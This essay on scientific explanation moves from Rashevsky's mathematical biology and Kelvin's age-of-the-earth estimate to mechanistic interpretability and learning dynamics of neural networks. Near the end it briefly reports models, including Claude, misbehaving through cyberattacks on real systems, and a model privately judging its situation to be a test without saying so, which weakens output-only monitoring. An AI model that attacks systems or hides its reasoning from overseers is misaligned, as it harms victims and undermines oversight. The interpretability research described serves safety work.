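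Rashevsky replied that cells are so complicated that one has to begin with oversimplified cases, even ones that don't exist, and add the complications later. This is a respectable defence of idealisation, provided someone does add the complications. He also wrote that his subject was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". By the mid-1940s he had published on the movement of snakes, the flight of birds and the sizes of cities. His former student Alvin Weinberg thought he worked on so many topics that he could hardly carry any model to a crucial test.

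Lewontin presents the episode as a clash of cultures, in which Rashevsky overlooked biologists' conviction that idealisation loses the real behaviour of organisms. Abraham's history supports this only in part. Biologists of the period made good use of the mathematical genetics of Fisher, Haldane and Wright, which was just as idealised but had testable consequences. Physicists wanted predictions too. Edward Condon wrote in 1938 that a theory should suggest the results of future experiments, and Rashevsky's work was also poor physics by that standard.

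### Did the Chicago school leave a trace?

Rashevsky moved to the University of Chicago in 1934 with Rockefeller money and built up a school of mathematical biology there. According to Lewontin, the university in effect closed it in the late 1960s, "leaving no lasting trace". Lewontin was himself involved, because he appointed Rashevsky's successor while he was an associate dean at Chicago. The dean had refused Rashevsky's own candidate, and Rashevsky resigned in protest in 1964.

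The school declined partly for reasons other than how scientists judged its explanations. In the mid-1950s the university, which had a large deficit, cut the school's budget. Former members said the cut was punishment for Rashevsky's refusal to get rid of colleagues whom a congressional committee suspected of communism. The dean of medicine denied that the cuts were excessive, but Rashevsky's supporters said the school had gone from seven full-time members to three. Abraham adds that the rise of molecular biology made the school's work look esoteric.

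Lewontin's phrase is a fair judgement of Rashevsky's theories but not of his school, which did leave traces. His journal still exists as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, and mathematical biologists founded a society in his memory. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, named him as an influence. In 1943 the journal published Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's logical model of nerve cells, a forerunner of artificial neural networks. Rashevsky's own theories have done less well, and some mathematical biologists today are keen to distance themselves from them.

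### Learning from model problems

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, gave the best-known account of how training could shape a scientist's standards. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and more fully in a postscript to its second edition, Kuhn argued that students learn a science mainly by working through model problems, which he called exemplars. For example, physics students learn early on that force equals mass times acceleration, but this is of little use until they have practised applying it. For a weight m on a string of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical, the law becomes:

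mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

After enough of these exercises, students can look at an unfamiliar system and see that it is like a pendulum.

The exercises also teach students what they can leave out. They treat the weight as a point, the string as massless and the air as having no effect. Teachers usually then replace sin θ with θ, which at 10 degrees is wrong by only half a per cent. A student who has solved hundreds of such problems has repeatedly seen false assumptions give good answers. A biology student is more likely to learn from cases like the fruit-fly embryo, where removing one protein makes a stripe spread. If Kuhn is right, each will tend to be satisfied by explanations like the ones they practised on. Scientists' own research may also affect which explanations they accept. Abraham quotes the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, who suggested in 1965 that biologists feel uncomfortable with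 models that omit details they have spent years studying.

Psychologists have some evidence that training changes which problems look alike. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group the problems by the objects involved, such as springs or slopes, while the PhD students tended to group them by the principle they would use to solve them, such as conservation of energy. Seeing that a layer of amoebae is like a heated fluid takes a similar skill. But the study's sample was tiny, and people who already think this way may be more likely to start a PhD in physics.

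A case study of a biology course suggests that students' standards can depend on the example. Jessica Watkins and Andrew Elby (2013) described a student who disliked a diffusion equation because she thought biology should be about tangible things. The same student was enthusiastic about a mathematical argument for why large animals need disproportionately thick legs. Doubling all of an animal's dimensions makes it eight times as heavy, but makes its legs only four times as strong. The student seems to have objected only to equations that didn't help her understand an animal.

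Kimmo Eriksson (2012) compared people from different fields more directly. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one of which had an added sentence with an equation that made no sense there. Overall, people rated the abstract with the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. Training in these subjects may therefore make people less easily impressed by mathematics, although Eriksson asked about the quality of research in general and did not separate physicists from biologists.

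Biologists' dislike of equations may also be less unusual than people think. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson (2012) found that papers on ecology and evolution received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. They later analysed a leading physics journal and found that its papers with many equations also received fewer citations. None of these studies asked scientists to judge rival explanations of the same thing. The evidence for epistemological cultures comes mostly from histories like those of Rashevsky and the slime mould, in which training is only one of many differences between the two sides.

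### The radio

Some biologists blame their own education. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined colleagues trying to mend an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the radio goes silent without its extendable aerial, and name the aerial the Most Important Component. A rival would find that some radios need a graphite rod instead, and name the rod the Really Important Component. After a long controversy, someone would discover the switch that selects between them.

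These methods would work if a part had visibly burnt out, but they would probably fail if several adjustable parts were slightly out of tune, because such parts look normal and have all the right connections. An engineer could mend the radio, because circuit diagrams use standard symbols and give a value for each component, so the engineer can calculate what the circuit should do. Lazebnik hoped that biology students would one day be required to learn a similar language.

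Lazebnik was complaining that biologists describe mechanisms too vaguely, not arguing for mathematical models over mechanisms. A circuit diagram meets Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement about as well as any model could, because its symbols stand for real parts and its lines for real connections. Engineers and physicists both use more mathematics than most biologists, but an engineer with a circuit diagram explains things very differently from a physicist with a lattice gas.

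The radio was a thought experiment, but *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* describes a similar test that Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later carried out. They applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose workings engineers fully understand. When they disabled transistors one by one in a simulation, they found some that the game *Donkey Kong* needed and other games didn't. But none of the chip's transistors is there specifically to run *Donkey Kong*, so this finding reveals little about how the chip works.

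In *mSphere of Influence*, Schultz (2023), who started out as an electrical engineer, points out that a radio comes with a manual, whereas a cell is the product of evolution. Engineers can read a circuit diagram partly because other engineers designed the circuit, so their success with radios doesn't show that they would do better than biologists with cells.

### Formal models and the age of the earth

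In *Beware the tail that wags the dog*, Gunawardena (2014) rejects the idea that formal, mathematical models are inherently better than informal ones, such as arrows on a whiteboard. A biologist can draw an arrow from protein X without deciding whether X comes from a chicken or a fly, and come back to the question if it turns out to matter. In a formal model, the equations have to include every assumption, and a small change to one assumption can change the conclusion. But formal models allow much longer chains of exact reasoning.

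Gunawardena's best example is the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the earth. Kelvin assumed that the earth began as hot rock and had been cooling by conduction ever since. The ground gets warmer with depth, and the rate at which it does so, G, falls as the planet cools. If the rock started at a temperature T above that of the surface, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through it, the age is:

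t = T² / (πκG²)

With a T of 3,900°C, a rise of one degree per 27 metres of depth, and a κ of 1.2 square millimetres per second, this gives about 93 million years. Kelvin's estimate was about 100 million. Darwin thought natural selection needed far longer, but his evidence was informal. He once tried to calculate the age of a geological formation in southern England, but the result was so rough that he withdrew it. Kelvin's figure seriously damaged the case for natural selection. The earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

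Gunawardena attributes the error to radioactivity, a source of heat that Kelvin didn't know about. Geophysicists have since argued that Kelvin made a bigger mistake in assuming that heat travels through the earth's interior only by conduction. Hot rock also flows slowly upwards, which keeps the ground near the surface warm for much longer. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry argued in 1895 that better heat transport inside the earth could raise the estimate to billions of years. Both explanations place the error in Kelvin's assumptions rather than his mathematics.

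Gunawardena's other example is less convincing. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that it was futile to look for matching genes in distantly related animals. Biologists have since found that a chicken gene can largely replace its counterpart in a fly. Gunawardena suspects that Mayr relied too heavily on population genetics, whose equations leave out how organisms develop. But Mayr was a well-known critic of those equations and mocked them as "beanbag genetics", so they are an unlikely source of his mistake.

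These writers' training is a poor guide to the kind of model they favour. BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not* (2014) notes that Gunawardena, who defends informal models, is a mathematician by training. Lazebnik, who wants formal ones, is an experimental biologist. People who write essays about the gap between two fields are probably not typical of either, but they show that scientists can change their standards.

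### Schooling, subject matter and purpose

Biologists may also distrust idealisation because of what they study. Organisms vary and each is the product of a particular history, whereas electrons are all identical, so a physicist loses nothing by treating them alike. Keller makes this point in a 2007 essay in *Nature* and suggests that generalisations in biology may have to be provisional. MindBlog's *A clash of two cultures* (2007) quotes the essay at length. *Immunological Paradigms, Mechanisms, and Models* adds that modellers' assumptions become less certain at higher levels of organisation, because they depend on guesswork instead of fundamental laws.

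*The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* goes much further, using results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the ordinary rules of mathematics don't apply to biology. That claim is hard to reconcile with the success of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations or of Fisher's argument about sex ratios. *Models in biology* (2015) describes models of cell division that made surprising predictions, which experiments later confirmed.

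Scientists' purposes also affect which explanations they accept. Lazebnik mocks the drug industry's mantra, "Give me a target!", but a doctor does need something to act on. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replies to Lazebnik that biologists can now edit genomes to change how organisms behave without understanding them deeply. An explanation based on universality often helps little with such work, because it leaves out the details of the parts and so gives little guidance on which part to change.

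The careers of physicists who became biologists suggest that subject matter strongly influences which explanations scientists accept. Francis Crick studied physics, then helped to explain heredity by the structure of DNA. Walter Gilbert, a theoretical physicist, went on to isolate a protein that switches genes off. Once they worked on genes, both looked for parts and what the parts do. But Rashevsky and Lillie studied the same process, with much the same physical picture, and had different ideas of what a theory of it should achieve. That difference more likely came from training or temperament.

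A better test would ask the same questions of physicists and biologists who all study slime moulds. They would first judge several explanations of why an even layer of cells starts to gather when it does, then say which explanation would be most useful for stopping the cells from gathering. If subject matter and purpose account for the difference between the two groups, their answers should be similar and should change in similar ways from the first question to the second. If training accounts for it, the groups should still differ on both questions.

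Even then, the gap might only reflect who chooses to study physics. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign biology students to a modelling course or to extra laboratory work, and compare their judgements before and after. Until someone does this, the most reasonable view is that training has some effect, mainly by giving scientists a stock of examples, but that Keller's cultures also depend a good deal on what scientists study and what they want to do with it.

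### Does either side make a mistake?

Scientists can have different standards for explanations without any of them being wrong. Keller told Tollefson that scientists are like the blind men who each feel a different part of an elephant. Someone who wants to know why cells gather now and someone who wants to know which protein makes them sensitive to cAMP can both have good explanations. Different standards also don't imply that the truth varies from one culture to another, and Hull defends Keller against this reading in American Scientist. Scientists' training doesn't affect whether slime moulds have founder cells.

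But a standard can be bad if it protects an explanation from evidence. Rashevsky's did this, because a theory can be consistent and beautiful regardless of how sea-urchin eggs behave. Biologists who assumed that a centre needs a special cell made a similar mistake. They could treat every new centre as a sign of another founder cell, even though the number of centres was equally consistent with a population of identical cells.

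## Mechanistic explanation of trained neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every number in a network, change any of them and repeat an experiment exactly, whereas a biologist looking for founder cells can see only a little of what happens inside an amoeba. Even so, the researchers often can't explain how a network does what it does.

An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A large language model has billions of weights, and no engineer chose them. A training program starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the network's answers improve. This process leaves no record of what any weight is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy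 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the position of researchers who study these networks to that of a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Such a physicist would still have work to do to explain a thunderstorm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that cause it.

### Neurons, features and circuits

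Individual neurons were the obvious candidates for the parts in a mechanistic explanation of a neural network. In networks that recognise images, some neurons respond to one thing, such as a vertical edge. Others seem to respond to several unrelated things, and the most famous of these responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that can spread across many neurons. Suppose a cat raises the activity of neurons 1 and 2 equally, while a car raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2 by the same amount. Neuron 1 alone doesn't distinguish cats from cars, but the sum of the two activities rises only for cats and the difference only for cars. To find such combinations in a real network, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long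 list of patterns, using only a few at a time.

The word "feature" causes some confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a pattern inside the network and for what the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Someone could know a fact about content, such as that a language model represents which language a text is in, without knowing which neurons are involved.

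A circuit is a set of features or other components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether a component belongs to the circuit, researchers can switch it off (ablation) or replace its activity with activity from a different sentence (patching). For example, they might patch in its activity from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the network's output then changes from "Mary" to "John", the component probably carries information about who gives the drink.

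Without such an intervention, researchers can easily overrate their findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a researcher can decode from a network's activity and information that the network uses. Some language models encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task, so a researcher could decode these properties even though they are not part of the mechanism.

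### A network that adds on a circle

The classic worked example is a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. Its four "attention heads" combine information about the two numbers and pass it to a layer of 512 neurons.

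The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. With k = 14, for example, 100 becomes 44/113 of a full turn, because 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The number 20 becomes 54/113 of a turn. The two angles add up to 98/113 of a turn, which is also the angle for 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. This works because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, just as adding 113 leaves the remainder unchanged.

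The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, with x = wa and y = wb:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value. But with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998, and a slight error could make it outscore the right answer. The network adds the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 15 scores only about 1.4.

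Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that convert the input numbers into activity. These weights make substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six. Because the waves might be a by-product of something else, the team also examined the weights that lead from the neurons to the scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, make up nearly all of these weights. When the team projected the neurons' activity onto each pattern, the values predicted by the identities accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

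The interventions are the best evidence. The team measured the network's error by its loss, which is lower for better answers. A network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of about 4.73, and the trained network's loss was about 0.0000002. When the team removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27. When they kept only those patterns, it fell to half its original value. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, and the accuracy didn't change.

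This is close to what Craver calls a how-actually explanation, though slightly idealised. The formulas describe a tidier network than the real one, which is why removing everything they leave out reduces the error. The other 79 neurons fit a single-frequency formula less well.

Knowing the mechanism allowed Nanda and colleagues to track how it formed. They took versions of the network from different stages of training, removed the five frequencies, and measured how much worse each version did on sums it had memorised. From about pass 1,400 the damage grew steadily, so the network was coming to depend on the waves, although its ordinary results on old and new sums hardly changed until about pass 9,400. Then the training program's pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. The jump therefore followed a long, gradual build-up, but the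 researchers could not predict when it would come. Physicists often answer such questions with a critical threshold.

### Other ways to add

It would be natural to conclude that this is how networks add. Later in 2023, however, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that small changes to a network's design can lead it to a different method. They called it the "pizza" method, and the one that Nanda and colleagues had found the "clock". The pizza method also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the average of the two points. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, because:

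cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

The same holds for the sines, with sin((x + y)/2) as the last factor. For example, the average of the points at 20° and 80° lies at an angle of 50°, and doubling this gives 100°, the sum of the two angles.

Both methods give the right answers, but researchers can tell them apart by the factor cos((x − y)/2). The average of the points at 20° and 80° is 87% of the way from the centre of the circle to its edge. Points at −30° and 130° also add up to 100°, but their average is only 17% of the way out, so the pizza method gives the right answer a much lower score. The clock method gives it the same score in both cases. So the two explanations differ on what would happen to the score if the numbers were further apart but had the same sum.

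*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes an even larger difference in earlier findings. Simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper also proposes that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. As with Ross's neurons, the right level of description depends on what is being explained. An abstract algorithm could explain why such different networks all succeed, but explaining why one network's outputs are less certain for some sums than for others would require the details of the pizza method.

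A mechanism can also go unnoticed because researchers describe it with the wrong mathematics. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but researchers who looked for waves in such networks found every frequency and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the way they had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, one can add the exponents and look up the fifth power, which is 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network again turns out to be adding on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add from pictures of numbers.

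### Philosophers' standards

Philosophers have mostly welcomed this research as a search for mechanisms in their sense of the word. In 2024 Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that AI researchers should do more of it. Much work on "explainable AI" deals with a system piece by piece, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that led to one decision. Kästner and Crook think this does not show people how the system works as a whole, which they need to understand to judge whether it is safe. They recommend that AI researchers coordinate many kinds of experiment, as biologists do to discover mechanisms.

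The account of the modular-addition network meets Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. The cosines and sines it describes correspond to patterns of activity in the network, and the interventions are evidence for the dependencies between them. But nobody could have identified these parts from a wiring diagram, since each is spread over dozens of neurons.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activity, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. They add that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception.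 They also defend the study of outward behaviour, which interpretability researchers sometimes regard as second best. For example, a network's unusual errors can suggest which method it is using before anyone examines its internals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that are really in it), causal-mechanistic (tracing the steps from input to output) and falsifiable (making predictions that could fail). On their view, a network's learned structure already contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's actual values on some stated range of inputs. This is stricter than matching the outputs. Long division would give the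 same answers as the modular-addition network, but it would fail this test because its intermediate steps are different.

This makes faithfulness fairly well defined, once researchers have agreed how to measure a match. But it can't be the only standard, because a complete list of the weights matches every intermediate value perfectly and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude the list because they also think a good explanation compresses what it explains. Researchers then have to trade faithfulness against brevity, and they may reasonably do so differently for different purposes. Williams and colleagues seem to be right about this. Some explanations are still incompatible, though. An organ and its cells can both be real parts of an animal, but the clock and pizza methods predict different scores, so they can't both be complete accounts of the same network.

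### Rival explanations of one network

The usual tests sometimes don't distinguish between two explanations. An invented network, for example, answers "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. The value of its first hidden neuron is the number of inputs that are on. The value of the second is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the first value minus twice the second, and the network answers "yes" if the output is more than a half.

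One explanation is that the first neuron detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are, and the network outputs "yes" when only the first condition is met. Another is that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Both explanations give the right answer for every combination of inputs. They also correctly predict what happens when a researcher copies either neuron's value from any combination of inputs to any other, as long as the researcher records only "yes" or "no". By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, counting is the better explanation, because the first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Comparing intermediate values can therefore sometimes decide between explanations that behavioural tests can't distinguish.

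In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether mechanistic explanations are unique, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate. They found that several different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms could fit. The team suggested that researchers might not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for engineering, but less so for predicting what the network will do in untested circumstances, where the rival explanations may give different predictions.

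Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid part of the difficulty by asking whether two networks work in the same way, without first describing how either works. They alter the components of each network that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should have the same interpretation as the original. If the two networks work in the same way, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second as it is to the first.

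The method was tested on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks were built by hand to solve it in six ways, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks were scored on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with the same interpretation scored high, pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

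Sun and Toneva then tried the method on language models that complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Other researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this and models in the Pythia family another. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models unexpectedly resembled GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. They would need an argument that the differences between the two models don't matter, much like the arguments that justify minimal models.

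### Lessons from a microprocessor

Even with perfect access to a system, researchers can find parts that matter without learning what those parts do. The standard cautionary example is Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor that ran *Donkey Kong*, a chip with about 3,500 transistors. Using three old video games, they disabled transistors and also recorded their activity, as neuroscientists do with brain cells. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were "tuned" to brightness. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised, with separate parts for storing numbers and doing arithmetic.

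The study is a harsh test in some respects. A brain keeps working when single cells die, while the loss of one transistor can stop a chip. Three games are also a very small range of behaviour, and a researcher free to write new programs for the chip could have designed much more informative experiments. Interpretability researchers have this freedom with neural networks, but they use many of the methods that failed on the chip, so the result should worry them at least a little.

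Hu and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as confusing causal relevance with causal role. Switching off a part shows that it matters, but the result may fit several accounts of what the part does. Other parts may also respond to the damage. When neuroscientists briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but if they remove the region permanently, the song recovers. Similarly, when researchers switch off attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. A small effect may therefore mean that the heads do little, or that other components have compensated.

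Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation a part is supposed to perform, then work out which other quantities should change if they disturb it and which should stay the same. They also recommend treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis, working out how the parts depend on one another, and checking which findings hold in other networks or with other methods of measurement. The modular-addition study by Nanda and colleagues does most of this. Their account predicted what each pattern of activity should be, and they could check those predictions numerically. It helped a great deal that mathematicians already understood the task, since there is no comparable mathematics for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

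In 2019 Kording and Timothy Lillicrap pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network contains millions of weights. They suggested that it may be much easier to understand how such a network learns than what it has learned, and that the same may be true of brains. This is a good reason to study learning, but trained networks still need to be studied too, because the clock and pizza networks learned different algorithms for the same task through much the same training procedure.

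### Explaining a stand-in

Researchers studying large language models have often explained a simplified copy of the network instead of the network itself. A sparse autoencoder's list of patterns is one such copy, and early ones were poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicted text when its activity at a single layer was passed through one of the best autoencoders of the time. It typically did about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole circuit would require doing this at several layers.

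The circuit-tracing method that Anthropic published in 2025 also uses a stand-in, which replaces the model's neuron layers with a large set of features trained to imitate them. The best stand-in chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added correction terms that made the stand-in match the original exactly, and held fixed the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words. They could then draw a graph of how the features influence one another.

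For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for this sentence leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from these to "Austin". When researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The replacement network is an idealisation, and this experiment gives a reason to think its result also holds for the original model. The correction terms give no such reason, because they stand for whatever the features failed to capture and guarantee that the replacement network gives the right answer whether or not the features explain it. Because the attention is fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to the words it did. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter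 of the prompts they tried. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* largely follows the same method, which shows that other groups can at least build and examine such graphs.

Some researchers now think it was a mistake to move away from studying individual neurons. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the circuit that persuaded many people that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In that circuit, a feature for cars appeared to be spread across neurons for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to carry the information about cars. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.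 In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools and a different model.

If this holds up, researchers can study a network's own parts and worry much less about stand-ins. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. The percentages also measure how many neurons have recognisable content, whereas a mechanistic explanation also requires knowing how the parts combine, as the modular-addition network illustrates.

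### The retreat from complete explanation

The largest research groups have meanwhile lowered their aims. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Nanda had done most of the work of reverse-engineering the modular-addition network.

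Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems.

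*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language using two copies of the model. One copy turns a snapshot of activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, although they became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took its situation to be a test without mentioning this in its answers. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

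A description of this kind is not a mechanistic explanation. In Williams and colleagues' terms, it gives the content of the activity but not the vehicle, and it doesn't show how one state leads to the next. It may still be enough for many safety purposes, just as a sailor can use a barometer without knowing what causes storms. But sailors have good reason to trust barometers, because physicists know how air pressure moves the needle and why the pressure falls before a storm. Nobody yet has an equally good account of why the written descriptions are right when they are. Lindsey nevertheless thinks it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

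## Idealised models of how neural networks learn

Some questions about neural networks concern many networks at once. For example, a network's error during training often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, flattens out and drops again. Networks with quite different designs learn this way, so examining the parts of one network would at best explain why that network's error follows the pattern. To explain why the pattern is so common, some researchers study simplified networks whose training they can work out mathematically.

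In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of deep learning (the training of networks with several layers) built largely in this way. The theory would predict overall quantities, such as a network's average error, instead of following each weight. They hope that mechanistic interpretability will become the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics.

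Their evidence that such a theory is possible includes simplified networks with exact solutions, the behaviour of infinitely large networks, simple laws that real networks obey, better methods for choosing training settings, and similarities between networks with different designs. They also point out that researchers know the exact rule by which training changes the weights. Developing the theory is difficult because so many weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data.

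### A network that learns about two birds

The standard example of a solvable network is the deep linear network, whose neurons add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total unchanged. Extra layers don't let such a network compute anything new, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. But they do change how it learns, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

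Suppose a network has to learn about two birds. For a canary, it should output 2 for singing and 1 for hopping. For a robin, it should output 1 for singing and 2 for hopping. We can split this task into two patterns. The first is what the birds have in common. Adding their scores gives 3 for singing and 3 for hopping, so this pattern has a strength of 3. The second is how they differ. Subtracting the robin's scores from the canary's gives 1 for singing and −1 for hopping, so this pattern has a strength of 1. For larger tasks, researchers find the patterns and their strengths with a standard technique called singular value decomposition.

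Now take a single pattern of strength s. In the simplest case, its signal passes through one weight, a, in the first layer and another, b, in the second. The strength that the network has learned so far is u = ab. Training changes each weight so as to reduce the squared error (s − ab)², which gives:

da/dt = b(s − ab)/T

db/dt = a(s − ab)/T

The time constant T is larger if the training program takes smaller steps. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, because adjusting the first weight has little effect on the output while the second is tiny. If both weights start out small, learning is therefore very slow at first. If they also start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

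du/dt = 2u(s − u)/T

The learned strength u rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If it starts at u₀, it reaches half of s after a time:

t = (T/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the pattern of strength 3 after (T/6) ln 2,999, or about 1.33T, and the pattern of strength 1 after (T/2) ln 999, or about 3.45T.

With these times, the network learns in stages. When it has half learned what the birds have in common, it has learned only about 1.4% of the difference between them. After 2T it outputs roughly 1.5 for both singing and hopping, whichever bird it is given, so it has learned what the birds do on average but barely distinguishes them. The total squared error starts at 10 and falls to about 1 by 1.7T. It is still about 0.8 at 2.35T, then falls towards zero as the network learns the difference.

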